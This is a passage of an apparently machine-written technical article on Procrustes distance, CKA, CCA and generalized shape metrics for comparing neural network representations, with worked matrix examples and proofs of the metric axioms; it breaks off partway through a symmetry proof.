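# Procrustes distance and generalized shape metrics for comparing neural network representations

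## Activation matrices and what makes a number a distance

Shape metrics are distances between the internal representations of neural networks. A neural network passes an input, such as an image, through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units called neurons, and each neuron produces one number, its activation. A layer's activations together form its representation of the input. Two networks that learned the same task seldom match neuron by neuron, even when they arrange the inputs in much the same way, so a useful comparison has to ignore meaningless differences. The Procrustes distance, the best-known shape metric, rotates one representation to match the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference.

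The mathematics comes from statistical shape analysis, where David Kendall in the 1970s defined the shape of a set of points as what remains after ignoring position, rotation and size. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to artificial networks and brain recordings. Researchers already had many ways to score similarity, and *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) catalogues more than thirty measures. Most users read such scores as rankings (network A is more like B than like C) and compare only a few networks at a time. Williams and colleagues wanted to study thousands at once, which required distances in the strict mathematical sense.

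### The representation matrix

The representation matrix $X$ holds the activations of the $N$ neurons in one network layer for $M$ chosen inputs. Row $i$ is the layer's response to input $i$, a point in $N$-dimensional space, and column $j$ is neuron $j$'s response pattern across all the inputs. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (Harvey, Larsen and Williams, 2023) describes the matrix as an approximation to the function that the layer computes, sampled at $M$ points. Some layers, such as those of image networks, produce a block of numbers (height by width by channels) for each input. The simplest way to fit this block into $X$ is to flatten it into one row.

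A second network, given the same inputs in the same order, yields a matrix $Y$. Its rows correspond to the rows of $X$, but its columns do not correspond to the columns of $X$. A small example with three inputs and two neurons makes the trouble visible:

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

$Y$ is $X$ with its two columns swapped. The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, because renumbering them and rearranging the connections to match does not change the network's behaviour. Yet subtracting one matrix from the other leaves entries of $1$ and $-1$ in the first two rows, a difference as large as $X$ itself by the measure of size introduced below. If the first layer had 128 neurons and the second 512, the subtraction would be undefined because the matrices would have different numbers of columns.

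### Matrix tools

Centering subtracts each column's mean from that column, so a neuron's activations $(3,5,7)$ become $(-2,0,2)$. This is the same as multiplying the matrix on the left by $C=I-\frac1M\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. Centering removes each neuron's baseline, and therefore the position of the whole cloud of points. The columns of $X$ and $Y$ above already sum to zero, and every representation matrix from here on is centered unless stated otherwise.

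The Frobenius norm $\|A\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For $X$ it is $\sqrt4=2$. The inner product $\langle X,Y\rangle=\mathrm{Tr}[X^\top Y]$ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, which gives 2 for the pair above. (The trace, $\mathrm{Tr}$, is the sum of a square matrix's diagonal entries.) Norm and inner product fit together as they do for ordinary vectors:

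$$\|X-Y\|_F^2=\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\langle X,Y\rangle=4+4-4=4.$$

The Frobenius inner product and norm also define an angle between two matrices, with cosine $\langle X,Y\rangle/(\|X\|_F\|Y\|_F)$. For this pair the cosine is $2/4$ and the angle is 60 degrees, even though the two networks differ only in how their neurons are numbered.

An orthogonal matrix $Q$ satisfies $Q^\top Q=I$. Multiplying $X$ on the right by $Q$ rotates or reflects the rows of $X$ and preserves every distance and angle among them. Permutation matrices are a special case. The swap above is $Y=XP$ with $P=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$.

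Any matrix $A$ has a singular value decomposition $A=USV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $S$ is diagonal with non-negative entries, called the singular values. Any linear map is therefore a rotation or reflection, then a stretch along the axes, then another rotation or reflection. For example, the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(3,-2)$ has singular values 3 and 2. The nuclear norm $\|A\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values, here 5, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, here $\sqrt{13}\approx3.61$.

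Two kinds of summary matrix come out of $X$ and $Y$. The covariance $X^\top X$ records how the neurons of one network vary together, and the cross-covariance $X^\top Y$ how each neuron of one network varies with each neuron of the other:

$$X^\top X=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad X^\top Y=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both formulas omit the usual division by $M$, which would cancel in any score that corrects for overall scale. The singular values of this cross-covariance are 3 and 1, so its nuclear norm is 4.

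The kernel matrix $K_X=XX^\top$ works across inputs instead. It is $M$ by $M$, and each entry is the inner product between the responses to a pair of inputs:

$$K_X=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\0&1&-1\\-1&-1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

$Y$ has the same kernel as $X$, because $XP(XP)^\top=XPP^\top X^\top=XX^\top$, and the same holds for any orthogonal matrix in place of $P$. The squared distance between the responses to inputs $i$ and $j$ is $K_{ii}+K_{jj}-2K_{ij}$, so the kernel determines the geometry of the point cloud apart from its orientation. The kernel's size does not depend on the number of neurons, so one can compare layers of different widths. Harvey and colleagues use kernel matrices as a second way to obtain the Procrustes distance.

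### The axioms of a metric

A metric is a function $d$ that assigns a number to every pair of items and obeys three rules, for all $X$, $Y$ and $Z$:

- Equivalence: $d(X,Y)=0$ exactly when $X\sim Y$, meaning that the two are equivalent.
- Symmetry: $d(X,Y)=d(Y,X)$.
- Triangle inequality: $d(X,Y)\le d(X,Z)+d(Z,Y)$.

Textbooks often add that distances are never negative, but this follows from the three rules, since $0=d(X,X)\le d(X,Y)+d(Y,X)=2\,d(X,Y)$.

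The strict form of the equivalence rule requires $X=Y$, which would be useless for networks because it would treat $X$ and $XP$ as different. Williams and colleagues therefore require only $X\sim Y$. One chooses which transformations to ignore, then groups each matrix with every matrix those transformations can turn it into. Each group is an equivalence class, and $d$ is a metric on the set of classes. Similarly, the angle between two vectors of different lengths that point the same way is zero, so the angle is a distance between directions rather than vectors. The triangle inequality also guarantees that $d$ is the same whichever member of a class is used. If $X\sim X'$, then $d(X,Y)\le d(X,X')+d(X',Y)=d(X',Y)$, and swapping $X$ and $X'$ gives the reverse inequality, so $d(X,Y)=d(X',Y)$.

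Which transformations to ignore is a scientific choice. Ignoring rotations is a mistake when the axes have fixed meanings, as in Klabunde and colleagues' example of word embeddings with an axis that runs from "dark" to "bright". One might instead ignore every invertible linear transformation, because the network's next layer could undo it. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) objected in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that such transformations affect training. They also proved that when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, any score that ignores all invertible linear transformations gives the same value to every full-rank representation. They preferred to ignore only rotations, reflections and overall scale.

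A distance must be symmetric, which rules out using the share of variance explained by a linear regression that predicts $X$ from $Y$. Predicting $Y$ from $X$ generally gives a different number.

The triangle inequality is the rule that popular scores break. van Dongen and Enright (2012), in *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations*, paraphrase it as "detours take longer". It guarantees that if A and B both lie within 0.1 of C, they lie within 0.2 of each other. Clustering algorithms that group A and B because both resemble C rely on this, and proofs about the quality of hierarchical clustering and nearest-neighbour classification assume the inequality. Search algorithms use it to avoid computing some distances. Suppose a search for the network nearest to a query has found one at distance 5. If a reference network lies 10 from the query and a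 candidate lies 2 from the reference, the candidate is at least 8 from the query, so the search can skip it. If a score breaks the inequality, this bound may be wrong and the search may miss the true nearest neighbour, as *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (2021) points out.

### Linear CKA and mean CCA

Linear centered kernel alignment, or linear CKA, is the cosine of the angle between two kernel matrices:

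$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\mathrm{Tr}[K_XK_Y]}{\|K_X\|_F\,\|K_Y\|_F}=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

Kornblith and colleagues introduced linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) to the study of neural networks. It runs from 0 to 1 and does not change under rotation, reflection or overall rescaling of either representation. One can use the second form of the formula to compute it from covariances between neurons, without building the kernels.

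Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for the weighted sum of $X$'s neurons and the weighted sum of $Y$'s neurons that correlate best. It then looks for the next best pair, uncorrelated with the pairs already found, and so on. The correlations $\rho_1\ge\rho_2\ge\dots$ are the singular values of $\tilde X^\top\tilde Y$, where $\tilde X=X(X^\top X)^{-1/2}$ is a version of $X$ whose columns are uncorrelated and of unit length. Mean CCA is their average:

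$$\bar\rho(X,Y)=\frac{1}{N_{\min}}\sum_i\rho_i=\frac{\|\tilde X^\top\tilde Y\|_*}{N_{\min}},$$

with $N_{\min}$ the width of the narrower layer. It equals 1 for layers of equal width whenever an invertible linear transformation takes one to the other. Both scores remain in use: *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) employs linear CKA alongside a mean canonical correlation.

### From similarity to distance

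An obvious way to turn a similarity into a distance is to subtract it from one. *Knowledge distillation through geometry-aware representational alignment* (2025), which concerns training a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher", defines a distance as $1-\mathrm{CKA}$. This quantity is symmetric, never negative, and zero for equivalent representations, but it fails the triangle inequality, as an example with three very small networks can show.

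Take four inputs and two response patterns, $u_1=\frac12(1,1,-1,-1)^\top$ and $u_2=\frac12(1,-1,1,-1)^\top$. Both are centered, both have length one, and their inner product is zero. Network 1 has a single neuron with responses $u_1$. Network 3 has a single neuron with responses $u_2$. Network 2 has two neurons, one with each pattern. The kernels are

$$K_1=u_1u_1^\top,\qquad K_2=u_1u_1^\top+u_2u_2^\top,\qquad K_3=u_2u_2^\top.$$

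Since $u_1$ and $u_2$ are orthonormal, $\mathrm{Tr}[K_1K_2]=\mathrm{Tr}[K_2K_3]=1$ and $\mathrm{Tr}[K_1K_3]=0$. The Frobenius norms are $1$, $\sqrt2$ and $1$.

| Pair | CKA | 1 − CKA | arccos(CKA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks 1 and 2 | 0.707 | 0.293 | 45° |
| Networks 2 and 3 | 0.707 | 0.293 | 45° |
| Networks 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 90° |

Under $1-\mathrm{CKA}$, the distance from network 1 to network 3 is 1, but the distances through network 2 add up to only $0.293+0.293=0.586$, which violates the triangle inequality. Networks 1 and 3 are as far apart as possible, yet both appear close to network 2. Taking the arccosine of CKA gives the angle between two kernels, and the angles through network 2 add up to $45+45=90$ degrees, the same as the angle between networks 1 and 3. The triangle inequality now holds with equality because $K_2=K_1+K_3$ points exactly halfway between the other two kernels.

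That the angle always obeys the triangle inequality takes a short proof, which Williams and colleagues give for any space with an inner product. Let $A$, $B$ and $Z$ be three items of unit length, and let $\theta_{AB}$ be the angle between $A$ and $B$. Split $A$ into a part along $Z$ and a part perpendicular to it, $A=Z\cos\theta_{AZ}+U\sin\theta_{AZ}$, and likewise $B=Z\cos\theta_{ZB}+V\sin\theta_{ZB}$, where $U$ and $V$ are unit vectors perpendicular to $Z$. Multiplying out,

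$$\cos\theta_{AB}=\cos\theta_{AZ}\cos\theta_{ZB}+\langle U,V\rangle\sin\theta_{AZ}\sin\theta_{ZB}\ \ge\ \cos(\theta_{AZ}+\theta_{ZB}),$$

because $\langle U,V\rangle$ is at least $-1$ and the sines are non-negative. The cosine falls as the angle grows, so $\theta_{AB}\le\theta_{AZ}+\theta_{ZB}$. (If the two angles sum to more than 180 degrees there is nothing to prove.) Kernel matrices under the Frobenius inner product form such a space, so $\arccos(\mathrm{CKA})$ is a metric, even between layers of different widths.

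The dissimilarity $1-\cos\theta$ breaks the triangle inequality because it curves upward near zero, where it behaves like $\theta^2/2$. It is 0.0152 for a single step of 10 degrees but 0.0038 for each of two 5-degree steps, half as much in total. van Dongen and Enright prove that a function of the angle that starts at zero and curves upward there always breaks the inequality for some triple, while one that rises and curves downward over the whole range from 0 to 180 degrees preserves it. The square root $\sqrt{1-\cos\theta}$ rises and curves downward over that range, so $\sqrt{1-\mathrm{CKA}}$ is a metric. It is proportional to the Euclidean distance between the two kernels after each is scaled to unit norm. On the three networks, the two shorter distances sum to $0.541+0.541=1.082$, which exceeds the direct distance of 1. Because $1-\cos\theta$ curves upward near zero, violations should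 be expected in large collections of networks that closely resemble one another, and Williams and colleagues did find them in such collections.

None of these repairs changes the ranking of network pairs. If A is closer to B than to C under CKA, it is also closer under $1-\mathrm{CKA}$, $\sqrt{1-\mathrm{CKA}}$ and $\arccos(\mathrm{CKA})$, so a study that needs only the order of its pairs can skip the repair. The same goes for training a student network to match a single teacher, since no third network enters the comparison. The choice matters when an analysis adds or averages distances, or places networks as points in a space.

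Mean CCA also needs the arccosine to satisfy the triangle inequality. If network 2 is instead a single neuron with responses $(u_1+u_2)/\sqrt2$, the mean canonical correlations among the three one-neuron networks are again 0.707, 0.707 and 0, so the same violation occurs and the arccosine removes it. For layers of equal width, $\arccos(\bar\rho)$ is a metric, but for unequal widths it is not, because mean CCA divides by $N_{\min}$. The original two-neuron network 2 contains both $u_1$ and $u_2$ exactly, so its mean CCA with each of networks 1 and 3 is 1. The arccosine then puts it at distance zero from both, although they are 90 degrees apart. Dividing by $\sqrt{N_XN_Y}$ instead of $N_{\min}$ restores the 45-degree distance to each.

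## The orthogonal Procrustes problem and the shape of a point cloud

The arccosine repairs CKA and mean CCA after the fact. The Procrustes distance starts instead from an ordinary distance, the Frobenius norm of the difference between two matrices, and minimizes it over all rotations and reflections. Take two layers with two neurons each, and their responses to the same four inputs:

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-1&0\\0&1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&-2\\1&0\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

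Plotted as points, the rows of $X$ are the tips of a plus sign with arms of length 1. The rows of $Y$ are the tips of a plus sign with vertical arms of length 2 and horizontal arms of length 1. Inputs 1 and 2 lie on the horizontal arms in $X$ and on the vertical arms in $Y$. Every column sums to zero, so both matrices are centered. The squared entries of $X-Y$ sum to 14, so the raw distance is $\sqrt{14}\approx3.74$, which is larger than the norm of either matrix (2 for $X$ and 3.16 for $Y$).

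### Solving for the best alignment

The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the orthogonal matrix $Q$ that brings $YQ$ as close as possible to $X$. The distance that remains is the Procrustes distance:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\|X-YQ\|_F.$$

An orthogonal matrix for a layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 free angles, so a blind search would be impractical. But the problem has an exact solution, which takes four steps.

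First, expand the squared norm:

$$\|X-YQ\|_F^2=\|X\|_F^2+\|YQ\|_F^2-2\,\mathrm{Tr}[X^\top YQ].$$

Rotating or reflecting the rows of $Y$ does not change their lengths, so $\|YQ\|_F^2=\|Y\|_F^2$. Only the last term depends on $Q$, so the distance is smallest when $\mathrm{Tr}[X^\top YQ]$ is largest.

Second, take the singular value decomposition of the cross-covariance, $X^\top Y=USV^\top$, with singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge\sigma_N\ge0$ on the diagonal of $S$.

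Third, use the fact that $\mathrm{Tr}[AB]=\mathrm{Tr}[BA]$ to move $U$ to the other end of the product:

$$\mathrm{Tr}[USV^\top Q]=\mathrm{Tr}[S\,V^\top QU]=\sum_i\sigma_iT_{ii},\qquad T=V^\top QU.$$

$T$ is orthogonal because it is a product of orthogonal matrices. Its columns have length one, so no entry can exceed 1, and the sum is at most $\sum_i\sigma_i$. *Orthogonal, but not Orthonormal, Procrustes Problems* (Everson, 1997) gives essentially this argument.

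Fourth, the sum reaches its ceiling when $T=I$, which means $Q=VU^\top$. Since $\sum_i\sigma_i$ is the nuclear norm of $X^\top Y$, the minimum is

$$d(X,Y)^2=\mathrm{Tr}[X^\top X]+\mathrm{Tr}[Y^\top Y]-2\|X^\top Y\|_*.$$

For the two plus signs,

$$X^\top Y=\begin{pmatrix}0&4\\2&0\end{pmatrix}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}}_{U}\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}}_{S}\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}}_{V^\top},\qquad Q=VU^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

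The nuclear norm is $4+2=6$, so $d^2=4+10-12=2$ and $d\approx1.41$. Aligning $Y$ by hand gives the same result. Multiplying by $Q$ swaps the two columns of $Y$, which gives the rows $(2,0)$, $(-2,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. The last two rows match those of $X$, and the first two each differ by 1 in one coordinate, so the squared distance is $1+1=2$. Most of the raw distance of 3.74 came from the order of the neurons. The remaining 1.41 comes from the responses to inputs 1 and 2, which are twice as strong in $Y$ as in $X$.

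Williams and colleagues give the running time as $O(MN^2+N^3)$. Computing the cross-covariance takes about $MN^2$ multiplications, and decomposing it takes some multiple of $N^3$. With 10,000 inputs and 512 neurons, $MN^2$ is about 2.6 billion and $N^3$ about 134 million. Computing the distance without the alignment requires the singular values but not $U$ or $V$.

### Schönemann's solution and the name

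The problem came out of psychology. Factor analysis explains people's scores on many tests by a few underlying factors, whose axes can be rotated freely, so two studies may find the same factors but report different matrices. Schönemann (1966), in *A Generalized Solution of the Orthogonal Procrustes Problem*, solved the matching problem for any two real matrices of the same dimensions. His proof, which is longer than the one above, differentiates the squared error with respect to the entries of $Q$, using Lagrange multipliers to keep $Q$ orthogonal. The resulting equations also hold at the worst alignment, so he chose the signs of the singular vectors to make every singular value non-negative, which gives the minimum.

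He was not the only one to work on it. Ten Berge lists Green, Kristof, Fischer and Roppert, and Cliff alongside Schönemann as sources of the solution for two matrices. Green's version, from 1952, is in the present notation

$$Q=(Y^\top XX^\top Y)^{-1/2}\,Y^\top X,$$

which agrees with $VU^\top$ whenever the inverse exists. Green had to assume that neither matrix has redundant columns, and Schönemann's contribution was to drop that assumption. Neural networks break it all the time. A neuron that gives the same response to every chosen input becomes a column of zeros after centering. A layer with at least as many neurons as inputs always has redundant columns, because $M$ centered points span at most $M-1$ dimensions.

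Redundancy leaves the best alignment undetermined. Weisstein's *Orthogonal Procrustes Problem* states that $Q$ is unique if the cross-covariance is invertible and may not be otherwise. The minimum distance is the same for every best $Q$. Schönemann's own numerical example shows the ambiguity, though he does not remark on it. He places four points on the horizontal axis, at 0.9, 0.6, −0.6 and −0.9, and matches them to four points on the 45-degree line. He describes the solution as a rotation by 45 degrees, but the matrix he prints is a reflection. A 45-degree rotation fits equally well, because the two matrices differ only in how they map the vertical axis, and all four points lie on the horizontal one. Anyone who interprets the entries of $Q$, for instance to match neurons between two networks, should first check the cross-covariance for singular values at or near zero.

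Schönemann took the problem's name from a 1962 paper on factor analysis by Hurley and Cattell. In the Greek myth, as Everson retells it, Procrustes made his victims sleep on an iron bed and cut off or stretched their limbs until they fitted. The comparison is loose, since an orthogonal matrix doesn't cut or stretch anything. Crosilla's *Procrustes Analysis and Geodetic Sciences* describes how the technique later moved from factor analysis into the study of shape.

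### Landmarks, size-and-shape, and shape

Kendall came to the study of shape from probability theory. His 1977 note, "The Diffusion of Shape", is about how the shape of a set of randomly moving particles changes over time. He later applied the theory to archaeology, astronomy, geography and physical chemistry. The theory describes objects by their landmarks, which are labelled points that correspond from one object to the next. A biologist comparing vertebrae might mark the same few anatomical points on each bone. When two neural networks are compared, the inputs serve as landmarks. Image 17, for example, produces a point in each network's activation space, and the comparison matches those two points.

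*Shape Space and Distances*, a condensed version of a chapter in Dryden and Mardia's 1998 textbook, removes the irrelevant information one piece at a time and names each stage.

| Information removed | What remains |
|---|---|
| Position and scale | Pre-shape |
| Position and rotation | Size-and-shape |
| Position, scale and rotation | Shape |
| Position, rotation and reflection | Reflection size-and-shape |
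| Position, scale, rotation and reflection | Reflection shape |

Centering removes position. It also minimizes the squared distance between two sets of matched points over all translations, because that distance is smallest when their means coincide. Dividing the centered matrix $X$ by its Frobenius norm then removes scale and gives the pre-shape, $\hat X=X/\|X\|_F$. All pre-shapes have norm one, so they lie on a high-dimensional unit sphere.

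Rotation remains. Turning a pre-shape through every possible rotation traces out a set of points on the sphere, called a fibre. In two dimensions this set is a closed loop. Every point of a fibre has the same shape, so a shape *is* a fibre, and Kendall's shape space is the collection of all the fibres. For $M$ landmarks in $N$ dimensions, with more landmarks than dimensions, shape space has

$$MN-N-1-\tfrac12N(N-1)$$

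dimensions. Position accounts for the loss of $N$ of them, scale for one, and rotation for the rest. Four points in the plane have eight coordinates and a four-dimensional shape space. Triangles in the plane have a two-dimensional one. A layer of 100 neurons recorded on 1,000 inputs has 100,000 numbers and 94,949 dimensions of shape, so ignoring rotation removes only about 5 per cent of the freedom in the data.

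### The angular distance

The distance between two shapes is the shortest distance between their fibres. The shortest path along the surface of the sphere, or geodesic, is an arc of a great circle, like the route of a long-haul flight. On a sphere of radius one its length equals the angle between its endpoints. This gives the angular Procrustes distance, which Harvey and colleagues call the Riemannian shape distance:

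$$\theta(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\arccos\frac{\langle X,YQ\rangle}{\|X\|_F\|Y\|_F}=\arccos\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_*}{\|X\|_F\|Y\|_F}.$$

Here the minimum is over reflections as well as rotations, whereas Kendall's is over rotations only. Dividing by the norms does not change which $Q$ gives the largest trace, so no new optimization is needed. The cosine of $\theta$ is the Procrustes similarity, which ranges from 0 to 1. For the two plus signs it is $6/(2\sqrt{10})\approx0.949$, so $\theta\approx0.322$ radians, or about 18 degrees. The largest possible angle is 90 degrees, which occurs when every neuron of one network is uncorrelated with every neuron of the other.

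One can also measure the straight line through the inside of the sphere, which is the chord between the two closest points. Its length is the Procrustes distance between the two pre-shapes. Both have norm one, so the expansion of the squared norm gives $d(\hat X,\hat Y)^2=1+1-2\cos\theta$, or

$$\cos\theta(X,Y)=1-\tfrac12\,d\!\left(\frac{X}{\|X\|_F},\frac{Y}{\|Y\|_F}\right)^2.$$

In the example the squared chord is 0.103, and $1-0.103/2$ is again 0.949. The identity holds for matrices of norm one and fails for the raw ones, where $1-\frac12\cdot2=0$. For raw matrices the relation is the law of cosines:

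$$d(X,Y)^2=\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\|X\|_F\|Y\|_F\cos\theta(X,Y).$$

The two norms are two sides of a triangle, $\theta$ is the angle between them, and $d$ is the third side. Doubling every activation in $Y$ raises $d$ from 1.41 to 4.47 but leaves $\theta$ at 0.322. So $d$ includes differences in overall response strength, which is useful if those differences are meaningful. If strength depends on an arbitrary choice, such as how a layer is normalized, $\theta$ is safer. $d$ also grows with the number of inputs: presenting each input twice multiplies it by $\sqrt2$. Values of $d$ from test sets of different sizes are therefore comparable only after dividing by $\sqrt M$.

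The names vary between fields, and "Procrustes distance" is the most treacherous of them. Harvey and colleagues use it for $d$, while *Shape Space and Distances* uses it for the angle. That chapter also defines a partial Procrustes distance, which is the chord, and a full Procrustes distance, which allows a change of scale during the matching as well. Writing $c$ for the Procrustes similarity, and allowing reflections throughout, the four quantities for the two plus signs are:

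| Distance | Formula | Range | Value for $X$ and $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes distance $d$ | $\sqrt{\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*}$ | 0 and up | 1.414 |
| Angular Procrustes distance $\theta$ | $\arccos c$ | 0 to $\pi/2$ | 0.322 |
| Partial Procrustes distance | $\sqrt{2(1-c)}$ | 0 to $\sqrt2$ | 0.320 |
| Full Procrustes distance | $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ | 0 to 1 | 0.316 |

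The last three depend only on $c$, so they always rank pairs of networks in the same order. They are nearly equal for similar shapes and differ more for dissimilar ones, reaching maximum values of 1.571, 1.414 and 1.

The full distance normalizes both matrices before fitting a scale. Otherwise the error would depend on which matrix is scaled, so it would not be a distance. Without normalization, the multiple of $YQ$ closest to $X$ is $6/10=0.6$, with a squared error of 0.4, and the multiple of $X$ closest to $YQ$ is $6/4=1.5$, with a squared error of 1. After both matrices are scaled to norm one, the squared error is 0.1 in either direction.

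### Why networks need reflections

Kendall's theory permits rotations, whose matrices have determinant $+1$, but not reflections, whose matrices have determinant $-1$. The distinction is useful for bones and molecules, because no rotation turns a left hand into a right hand. For neurons, however, Harvey and colleagues point out that renumbering can amount to a reflection, and renumbering should make no difference. Swapping two neurons, for example, reflects the activation space across the hyperplane midway between their axes. Exactly half of all the ways to reorder a layer's neurons have determinant $-1$.

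Weisstein gives the version that allows only rotations, which for centered points is the Kabsch algorithm. If $VU^\top$ is a reflection, the algorithm flips the sign of the direction with the smallest singular value, $\sigma_N$. This changes $+\sigma_N$ to $-\sigma_N$ in the trace and raises the squared distance by $4\sigma_N$. For the two plus signs, the best alignment was a swap, which is a reflection. The best rotation is a quarter turn, which matches inputs 1 and 2 but puts inputs 3 and 4 in each other's places. The squared distance rises from 2 to 10, so $d$ becomes 3.16 and $\theta$ becomes 1.249 radians, or about 72 degrees.

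The three-input matrices from the previous section, where $Y$ is $X$ with its columns swapped, are a worse case. Their cross-covariance has singular values 3 and 1, so the squared distance is $4+4-2\cdot4=0$ if reflections are allowed, as it should be for two copies of the same layer. If only rotations are allowed, it is $4+4-2\cdot(3-1)=4$. This equals the squared distance before alignment, so no rotation brings the two copies any closer.

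The penalty shrinks with $\sigma_N$ and is often zero for wide layers. A flat paper cut-out of a left hand becomes a right hand when turned over, because it does not use the third dimension. In the same way, if the responses leave some direction of the activation space unused, a rotation through that direction can have the same effect on them as a reflection. This always happens when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, because the centered responses then cannot span the space and $\sigma_N=0$. The choice between rotations and reflections therefore matters most for small layers, or for layers reduced to a few dimensions.

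Some statistical methods also allow reflections. *Generalized procrustes analysis* (Gower, 1975) describes a method that translates, rotates, reflects and rescales each of many configurations to fit a common average. Researchers now also use it to average networks. *A multi-dimensional scaling approach to shape analysis* (Dryden, Kume and colleagues, 2008) proposes an alternative to Kendall's space for reflection shapes. In the terms of the first table, $d$ is a distance between reflection size-and-shapes and $\theta$ is a distance between reflection shapes.

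### Layers of different widths

Classical shape theory compares objects in a space of the same dimension, usually two or three. Networks seldom oblige. Add a third neuron to $Y$, with responses $(1,1,-1,-1)$ to the four inputs, and leave $X$ as it was. The difference $X-YQ$ no longer makes sense with a $3\times3$ matrix $Q$, but the formula with the nuclear norm still does, because a rectangular matrix has singular values too:

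$$X^\top Y=\begin{pmatrix}0&4&0\\2&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad\|X^\top Y\|_*=6,\qquad d^2=4+14-12=6.$$

The distance grows from 1.41 to 2.45 and the angle from 0.322 to 0.641 radians. Zero-padding, which gives $X$ a third neuron that never responds, produces the same result. Padding changes neither the lengths of the responses nor the distances between them, and it adds only zeros to the list of singular values. With padding, the alignment is again a rotation or reflection, now in three dimensions. After the best alignment, the first two neurons contribute 2 to the squared distance, as before. The third has nothing in $X$ to match, so it contributes all of its squared activity, which is 4.

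A third option, which Williams and colleagues offer alongside zero-padding, is to shrink the wider layer by principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the responses vary most. This can change the distance. The three neurons of the enlarged $Y$ are uncorrelated, with sums of squares 2, 8 and 4, so reducing $Y$ to two dimensions discards the first, which was the only one that matched the second neuron of $X$. The nuclear norm falls from 6 to 4, and $d$ becomes $\sqrt{4+12-8}\approx2.83$ instead of 2.45. PCA has little effect on the distance when it drops only directions with almost no variance, and it saves time on very wide layers, but the nuclear norm defines the distance without it.

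Two layers of different widths can have a distance of zero. Suppose a layer contains every neuron of $X$ twice, with each activation divided by $\sqrt2$. Its Procrustes distance from $X$ is zero because the inputs are arranged in the same way in both layers. Without the division, the copy is $\sqrt2$ times as large, so $d$ is $(\sqrt2-1)\|X\|_F\approx0.83$, while $\theta$ is still zero. Harvey and colleagues also show that both distances satisfy the triangle inequality for any mixture of widths, so one collection can include layers of 128 and 512 neurons.

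## Which alignments give a true distance between networks

The Procrustes distance ignores rotations and reflections, but one might want to ignore less, perhaps only the numbering of the neurons, or more, perhaps every invertible linear map. Williams and colleagues worked out which choices still give a metric. They call these metrics generalized shape metrics, and the two Procrustes distances $d$ and $\theta$ are among them.

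### The recipe

The recipe starts with a feature map $\phi$, which turns each network's matrix $X$ into a matrix $X^\phi$ with $M$ rows and $p$ columns, where $p$ is the same for every network. Centering is a feature map, and so are scaling to norm one, zero-padding, PCA and whitening (the subject of the next section). Next comes the alignment group $G$, a set of $p\times p$ matrices $T$ that should make no difference. The distance is whatever remains after the best alignment in $G$, measured as a length or as an angle:

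$$d(X,Y)=\min_{T\in G}\|X^\phi-Y^\phi T\|_F,\qquad \theta(X,Y)=\min_{T\in G}\arccos\langle X^\phi,\,Y^\phi T\rangle.$$

Williams and colleagues state that $d$ is a metric (Proposition 1) and that $\theta$ is also a metric, provided the feature map scales every matrix to norm one (Proposition 2). Two networks are at distance zero exactly when some $T$ in $G$ turns one feature matrix into the other. Every $T$ is linear, but the feature map need not be, so these distances also cover nonlinear alignments of the raw activations.

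Both propositions require $G$ to be a group of isometries. A group contains the identity matrix, the product of any two of its members, and the inverse of each member. An isometry $T$ leaves distances unchanged, so $\|XT-YT\|_F=\|X-Y\|_F$ for all $X$ and $Y$. Only orthogonal matrices have this property. $G$ must therefore be the set of all $p\times p$ orthogonal matrices, or a smaller set of them that is closed under products and inverses.

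### The proof, line by line

The same argument proves both propositions, because it works for any metric $g$ on the feature matrices. In Proposition 1, $g$ is the Frobenius distance, and in Proposition 2 it is the angle, whose triangle inequality we proved in the first section. We drop the superscript $\phi$, define $h(X,Y)=\min_{T\in G}g(X,YT)$, and let $T_{XY}$ be the member of $G$ that best aligns $Y$ to $X$.

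Since $g$ is a metric, $h(X,Y)=0$ exactly when $X=YT_{XY}$, which is what $X\sim Y$ means. The alignments form a group, so $\sim$ is an equivalence relation. The identity gives $X\sim X$, inverses make the relation symmetric, and products make it transitive.

Symmetry takes four lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
h(X,Y)&=g(X,\;YT_{XY})\\
&=g(XT_{XY}^{-1},\;Y)&&\text{(isometry)}\\
&=g(Y,\;XT_{XY}^{-1})&&\text{(symmetry of }g)\\
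&\ge h(Y,X)&&\text{(group: the inverse is in }G).
\end{aligned}$$

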